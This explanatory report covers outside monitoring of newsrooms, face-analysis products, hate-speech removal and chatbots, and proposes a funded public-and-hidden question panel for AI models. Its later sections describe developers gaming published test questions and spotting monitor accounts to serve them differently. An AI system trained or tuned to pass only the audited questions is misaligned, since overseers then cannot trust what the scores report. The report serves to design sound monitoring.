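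Software can count more often than people can. In 2018 the Financial Times found that only 21 percent of the people it quoted were women. It built a program that looks for pronouns and first names in articles and alerts editors to journalists who quote too few women (The Drum's *FT editorial bot flags articles devoid of female input* (2018)). Another of its programs, JanetBot, estimated the balance of men and women in photographs. According to Talking Biz News, the newspaper had to pause JanetBot in 2020 because its training photographs weren't racially diverse enough for it to recognize gender reliably.

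JanetBot's fault could have distorted a trend as well as a single count. Suppose such a program misidentifies women from some ethnic groups as men, and the newspaper begins to publish more pictures of those women. The measured share of women in its pictures could fall while the true share rises, and an editor who trusted the count would see a warning about a change the program was meant to encourage.

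### Who paid, and why two programmes closed

HealthNewsReview depended on two large funders, one after the other, and lost both. The Informed Medical Decisions Foundation supported it from 2005 until July 1, 2013, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists article *New funding will allow HealthNewsReview.org to resume, expand*. The foundation had merged with a company that produces information for patients, and the company withdrew the money. Schwitzer kept the site going for about a year and a half without a grant, a salary or paid writers, but it published no story reviews between April 2013 and January 2015, which left a gap of almost two years in its record.

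In 2014 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave the site $1.3 million over two years, which paid for full-time staff and more reviewers. The foundation renewed the grant for $1.6 million in 2016, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Respected health news media watchdog to shut down citing lack of funding*, and then declined to renew it a second time. Schwitzer approached at least 25 other possible funders without success, and the site stopped work in December 2018.

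Reviewing stories this way was expensive. The site published more than 3,200 reviews, including reviews of press releases (Lown Institute's *A final HealthNewsReview.org report card from 3,200+ systematic reviews*). About 1,300 of them date from the Arnold years, so the two grants come to roughly $2,200 per review. The true cost was lower, because the grants also paid for blog posts and podcasts.

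Schwitzer refused to save money by using fewer reviewers, a decision that he told Nieman Lab "probably did sign our death sentence". He also turned down money from the health industry, because the site existed largely to catch stories that repeated the industry's claims. That left foundations, but he found that the site didn't clearly fit either those that fund health care or those that fund journalism. He doubted that crowdfunding could ever raise enough.

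Media Doctor's experience suggests he was right to doubt it. The site had volunteer reviewers and a national award, but it stopped in 2012. In August 2017 its founders tried to raise $5,000 from the public to restart it, according to the University of Newcastle's *Globally recognised Hunter health group seeks pledges* (2017). In its appeal, Media Doctor Australia named funding as its main problem apart from bad health reporting itself. It planned to train members of the public to rate stories in place of the clinicians and researchers. This would have cut costs, but the new scores would have been comparable with the old ones only if both groups had rated some of the same stories.

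The counting projects did without large grants because almost anyone can do the counting. Volunteer teams pay for most of the Global Media Monitoring Project themselves, with some help from local donors, UN Women, the European Union and WACC, the Christian communication charity that coordinates it. The project has run this way for thirty years, but it can measure only one day in every five years. City relied on academics and students, and by 2022 it had cut its counting from every month to two months a year. At the BBC, the work took each team a few minutes a day, and existing salaries covered it. It didn't depend on an outside funder renewing a grant, but the BBC could end it if it lost interest, and it also decided what to count and which results to publish.

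## Do AI companies act on outside monitoring, and who would pay for it?

Technology companies have sometimes fixed a fault after outsiders measured it and publicly named the company. The best evidence comes from face analysis and social media, because chatbot monitors are too new to have much of a record. That evidence also suggests that companies may fix the faults outsiders test for and leave similar ones alone, so it matters who knows a monitor's questions. Running a large monitor would cost roughly half a million dollars a year, most of it for staff.

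### What happened after Gender Shades

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, Gender Shades, found that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a version that didn't name them in December 2017, then publicly named all three the following February.

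*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the group a program handled worst and the group it handled best.

| Company | Error, 2017 | Error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
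| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (added) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (added) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors first wrote to it, and the other two companies named in the audit took about six months. Kairos and Amazon, which the audit had not named, performed in 2018 much as the three named companies had before the audit.

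Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But the audit very likely had an effect, since IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The companies also hadn't received the test photographs, so they couldn't have trained their programs on them.

IBM's own figures show why someone outside a company should check its fixes. IBM repeated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99 percent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17 percent.

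The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Earlier public audits had covered Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai. On gender, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On age, which the earlier audits had not tested, it was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

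Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the audited tasks. The age gap doesn't prove this, because age is harder to guess and there was no earlier measurement for comparison. Still, if a monitor tested chatbots only on abortion, their answers might improve on abortion but not on immigration.

### Hate speech removals rose and then fell

Since 2016, the European Union has monitored how some of the largest technology companies handle illegal hate speech. That May, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of it within 24 hours and remove posts that turned out to be illegal. In each monitoring round, which lasted about six weeks, civil society groups reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what the companies did.

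Removals rose from 28 percent of reported posts in 2016 to 71 percent in 2020, according to EUbusiness. The later figures in the table come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), except those for the newest round, which come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*.

| Results published | Posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
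|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28% | – |
| 2020 | 71% | 90.4% |
| 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| 2026 (new method) | 60.6% | 57.7% |

The early rise was too large to be noise, with Facebook's removal rate going from 28 to 88 percent. But monitoring wasn't the only pressure on the companies, which had also just made a public promise to the Commission. It also didn't work on every company. Twitter removed less than half of the reported posts in all seven rounds up to 2022.

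The reason the figures then fell is less clear. One group of monitors thought the pandemic had distracted the platforms. The average can also mislead. It rose by a point in 2022, although YouTube, which went from 59 to 90 percent, was the only large platform to improve. The companies had promised only to review a majority of reports within a day, so the share they reviewed that quickly could fall from 90 to 58 percent without breaking the promise.

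More removals aren't always better. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the groups on 15.5 percent of the posts they reported to it. In the newest round, every platform tested except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). Many of the mistakes apparently came from groups using the wrong reporting channel. To get a perfect score, a platform would have had to delete posts it believed were legal. Similarly, ranking chatbots by how rarely they refuse would reward developers whose chatbots answer questions they should decline.

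### Did the companies know when they were being watched?

The Commission told the companies roughly when each round would take place. For *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, Michalon (2025) interviewed members of the groups that did the reporting. One said that in the companies' European offices, "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a round. Several pointed out that a platform can also recognize a round from the unusual pattern of reports. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when a round was under way, but doubted that this changed how they handled posts.

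Some of the groups tested this by running rounds without telling the companies. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated many of them, found a removal rate of 70.6 percent in its unannounced round in 2019, 1.1 points below the official round, according to a later INACH report. In the unannounced round in early 2020, the rate was 58 percent, which INACH's *Monitoring Report* calls a major drop from the official round a month earlier. In 2021, the unannounced rate was about 60 percent, against 62.8 percent in the official round (INACH).

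The 2020 drop may partly reflect a different mix of posts. That round covered 484 cases from nine countries, and a large share came from Croatia and Latvia, where the news had set off a wave of homophobic posts. Facebook removed every reported post in Germany and France but a much smaller proportion of those in Croatia.

Michalon makes a better comparison by using data that one coalition collected in both official and unannounced rounds. With few exceptions, the platforms removed more posts within 24 hours during the official rounds, sometimes far more. In 2023, INACH and 21 other groups began monitoring continuously, without gaps between rounds, and found that most of the companies fell well short of their commitments.

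Platforms also treated known monitors differently from ordinary users. In 2022, the removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for posts reported through special channels for "trusted flaggers" than for posts reported through the ordinary button. Some of the trusted flaggers' posts had already stayed up after an ordinary report, so the true difference may have been larger. A chatbot monitor with a special research account could similarly end up measuring a service that the public doesn't get.

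### Have AI developers responded?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, is the closest thing to a repeated public ranking of AI developers. The average score rose from 2023 to 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

The team wrote a new set of questions for 2025, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. A company that helps is also likely to score better, because it can supply information that outsiders would miss. The team approached 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the team wrote another six. Even so, the ranking hasn't produced steady progress, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that disclosure about changes after release was among the weakest areas in 2025.

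Outside research has had some influence on disclosure. Many developers now announce changes to their models, which Metaxa and Engler attribute partly to researchers who found drift in ChatGPT.

It is much harder to find a developer that changed its chatbot's answers on a sensitive topic because of outside monitoring. In one example, Microsoft removed AI summaries for the questions its search engine had failed in NPR's propaganda test. The response was quick but narrow, and it may not have helped someone who asked about the same falsehood in other words. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI reversed changes to GPT-4o and Grok within days, but under pressure from users rather than from a monitor.

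AI Watchman found that GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose, then returned to normal about a week later. This happened before the team had published its paper, so it isn't an example of a company acting on outside monitoring.

Older cases suggest that companies respond most readily when nobody wants to defend what their system did. Twitter stopped using a photo-cropping program in most previews after its bias became public, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). If this holds for chatbots, a monitor should have more success reporting an outdated crisis line or a wrong voting deadline than claiming that a model leans left, because a developer can dispute a claim of slant by choosing a different definition of neutral.

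### How a public panel can lose its value

If a monitor publishes its questions, anyone can repeat the test, check the scoring and see whether the questions are fair. But a developer can also raise its score without improving its product, by training the model on those questions or adding a rule to a filter. AI Watchman's requests would be easy to recognize, since each one begins with "repeat after me:" and continues with a Wikipedia page.

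If a monitor posts its questions and examples of good answers on the web, a developer may accidentally collect them along with the rest of its training text.

Training on the test isn't always harmful. If a public panel contains the registration deadline for every state, a developer that teaches its model all 50 deadlines has done what the monitor wanted. Training on the test is more harmful when the panel measures refusals or political slant, because its questions are only a sample of what people ask. A model could learn to answer ten published questions about abortion and still refuse thousands of similar ones.

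A hidden panel of questions is harder to train on, but the public has to trust whoever keeps it, because outsiders can't tell whether the questions are loaded or whether the monitor dropped those that gave inconvenient results. If the monitor rotates the questions, a change in the score may come from the new questions rather than the model.

### Using public and hidden questions together

A monitor can avoid most of these problems by writing all its questions first and then publishing a random half. Because the choice is random, the two halves should start with similar results.

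Suppose a model refuses 12 percent of the questions about abortion in both the public and hidden halves. A year later, it refuses 3 percent of the public ones and 11 percent of the hidden ones. Someone who saw only the public results would conclude that refusals had fallen by three quarters, but the hidden results show that most of the change is limited to the published questions. If refusals had fallen to about 3 percent in both halves, the model would really have become more willing to discuss abortion.

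With 4,000 questions, the plan could work like this:

1. The monitor publishes 2,000 questions and never changes them, which gives it a long series that anyone can check.
2. It keeps the other 2,000 hidden but publishes a hash of each one, a string computed from the question and some random text. Nobody can work out the question from the hash, but the monitor can't alter the question later without breaking the match.
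3. Every three months, it retires 200 hidden questions and publishes them with all the answers it has collected.
4. It asks the 200 replacements alongside the old questions for the three months before the switch, so that it can measure how much harder or easier they are.

This would add 5 percent to the number of queries and replace the whole hidden half every two and a half years. Small errors in step 4 would add up, so the public half would still be the better guide to long trends.

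The developer would still receive every hidden question. If the monitor asked each question 20 times, it would send each model 80,000 requests a week, and a developer could find the full set by searching its logs for questions that arrived exactly 20 times. As a safeguard, several partner organizations could ask a few hundred extra questions, once each, through ordinary accounts at irregular times. If those answers differ from the main series by more than the usual gap between the app and the API, the developer may be treating the monitor's account differently.

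### What a year of monitoring would cost

A monitor that covers 400 topics with ten questions each, asks every question 20 times and tests four models every week would send

400 × 10 × 20 × 4 × 52 = 16.64 million queries a year.

During the 2024 election campaign, Cen and colleagues made 2,487,530 requests to OpenAI for $17,222, including credits, or about 0.7 cents each. At that price, the queries would cost about $115,000 a year.

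That price may not apply to a monitor today. Answers in the election study were cut short and averaged only about 55 tokens, or 40 words. In the health study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.3's answers through the API averaged 268 words, or roughly 350 tokens. Models that reason before they answer can use many more tokens, and customers usually pay for those too. Token prices also vary widely between models. In the election study, Anthropic's output tokens cost an average of about $14 per million.

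The table gives the yearly cost of the answers alone, so readers can look up a model's current price and find the nearest figure.

| Tokens per answer, including reasoning | $2 per million tokens | $10 per million | $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $17,000 | $42,000 |
| 400 | $13,000 | $67,000 | $166,000 |
| 1,500 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $624,000 |

The questions add little to the cost because they are short, but web search can add much more. Each search in the election study cost about a tenth of a cent, so running one for every query would cost $16,000 a year. The model also has to read the results. If each search returned 5,000 tokens of web pages, reading them would cost another $250,000 a year at the roughly $3 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged in the election study.

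The simplest way to save money is to ask most questions fewer times. A monitor could ask 3,600 of its questions twice a week and keep the 20 repeats for 400 borderline ones. This would cut the number of queries by about four fifths and the cost from $115,000 to $22,000.

The total would fall much less, because people cost more than queries. Suppose the monitor employs an engineer, a researcher and an editor at $120,000 each, including benefits. It also pays people to read 300 answers per model every week to check the automatic grader. At a minute per answer and $30 an hour, this costs $31,000 a year. With $115,000 for queries, the total is about $506,000, compared with about $413,000 for the cheaper design.

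HealthNewsReview had a somewhat larger yearly budget in its best years, and it closed when its foundation stopped funding it. If the monitor shut down, a university library could cheaply preserve the saved answers, since a year of them would take up about 30 gigabytes.

### Who could pay?

Developers could give a monitor credits for free queries, as OpenAI and Google did for part of the election study. A monitor that relies on credits will be tempted to run more tests on the companies that provide them, and any company can stop providing them after a bad result. Credits also let the developer identify the monitor's account, which defeats the purpose of hidden questions. They are safest for funding the public half of the panel.

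Foundations can pay for staff and don't sell chatbots, but their grants usually run for only a few years. A monitor becomes more valuable the longer it runs, but a funder may prefer a new project to a fifth year of the same measurement. Metaxa and Engler urge foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure instead of paying for separate systems. Several teams could then use the same software, stored answers and repeated queries, and each could add its own questions. A fault in the shared software would affect everyone's results, so at least one small independent monitor should keep running as a check.

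Universities offer expertise and some protection from commercial pressure. But students graduate, and academic careers depend more on new findings than on continuing an existing series of measurements. City, University of London counted experts on the news for years and eventually had to do so less often.

Governments already pay for long-running surveys of education, family income and employment, and Metaxa and Engler think monitoring AI models deserves similar support. They want a future US president to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and start a programme on the information ecosystem. Government funding is vulnerable because one administration can end programmes that another started, as the need to revive the directorate shows.

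The European experience is more encouraging. The EU funded both the groups that helped with the Commission's official monitoring rounds and the unannounced rounds that cast doubt on the official results. But Michalon found that the groups worked without pay at first and that some began to receive EU funding only in 2018. One network complained that the monitoring had left it with less capacity for its main work.

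A levy would make developers pay for monitoring without letting them choose the monitor. If ten developers, each with $500 million in annual revenue, paid 0.01% of that revenue, they would raise $500,000 a year, nearly enough for the full budget above. The money wouldn't depend on any company's goodwill or a foundation's interests. But a levy would require a law, and developers would lobby over how an independent board spent the money. Whoever appointed the board could also influence what it measured.

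Mixed funding is probably the most realistic option, with a levy or public research money paying for the staff and the hidden questions, and credits covering the rest. No single funder should be able to end the series by withdrawing.

### Should a government run the monitor?

A government can pay for a monitor without running it. It has an interest in how chatbots describe its own record, and it can reward or punish developers as their customer and regulator. In 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Metaxa and Engler call the order misguided and harmful. If the government also scored models for political bias, a developer might change its model's answers to protect a contract, even if no law required it to.

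The definition of bias could also change with each election, so a model that one administration called neutral could fail under the next without having changed. Governments could also use the monitor to enforce restrictions on some subjects. Metaxa and Engler mention a warning from Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, that lawmakers may try to stop language models from giving information about reproductive rights. A state that passed such a law could use a weekly panel of abortion questions to find the chatbots that still answered.

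Even a well-meaning government may want its own programme to look successful. Michalon makes this point about the European Commission, which had promoted the hate speech agreement and published the results. Some Eastern European groups in the same study said their national governments were openly hostile to their work. A monitor run by those governments would probably have reported little hate speech.

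These objections are much weaker for questions with an official answer. An election office can readily check whether chatbots give the right deadline, and it could report errors to developers within hours. For contested subjects, a government could fund several independent monitors through multi-year grants and let them choose the questions, score the answers and decide whether to publish.

### Protection for the people who test

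A funded monitor could still lose its access or face a lawsuit. Many developers' terms might restrict testing. Metaxa and Engler expect some of the more adversarial companies to take legal action against public-interest research, as social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbour for auditing, monitoring and studies of users, and they want universities to be ready to defend their researchers.

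Metaxa and Engler also argue that developers would benefit from better evidence about their products and from the good reputation that comes from cooperating. This may persuade a company that expects to do well when monitored. But they conclude from two decades of social media research that scholars can't count on companies to provide data voluntarily.

A safe harbour that only blocks lawsuits wouldn't be enough for a monitor, because a developer could still close the monitor's account. The law would also need to stop developers from cutting off qualified monitors because of what they publish, and require notice and a reason before any closure. It should also let monitors use several ordinary accounts, because otherwise a developer could know exactly which questions came from the monitor.
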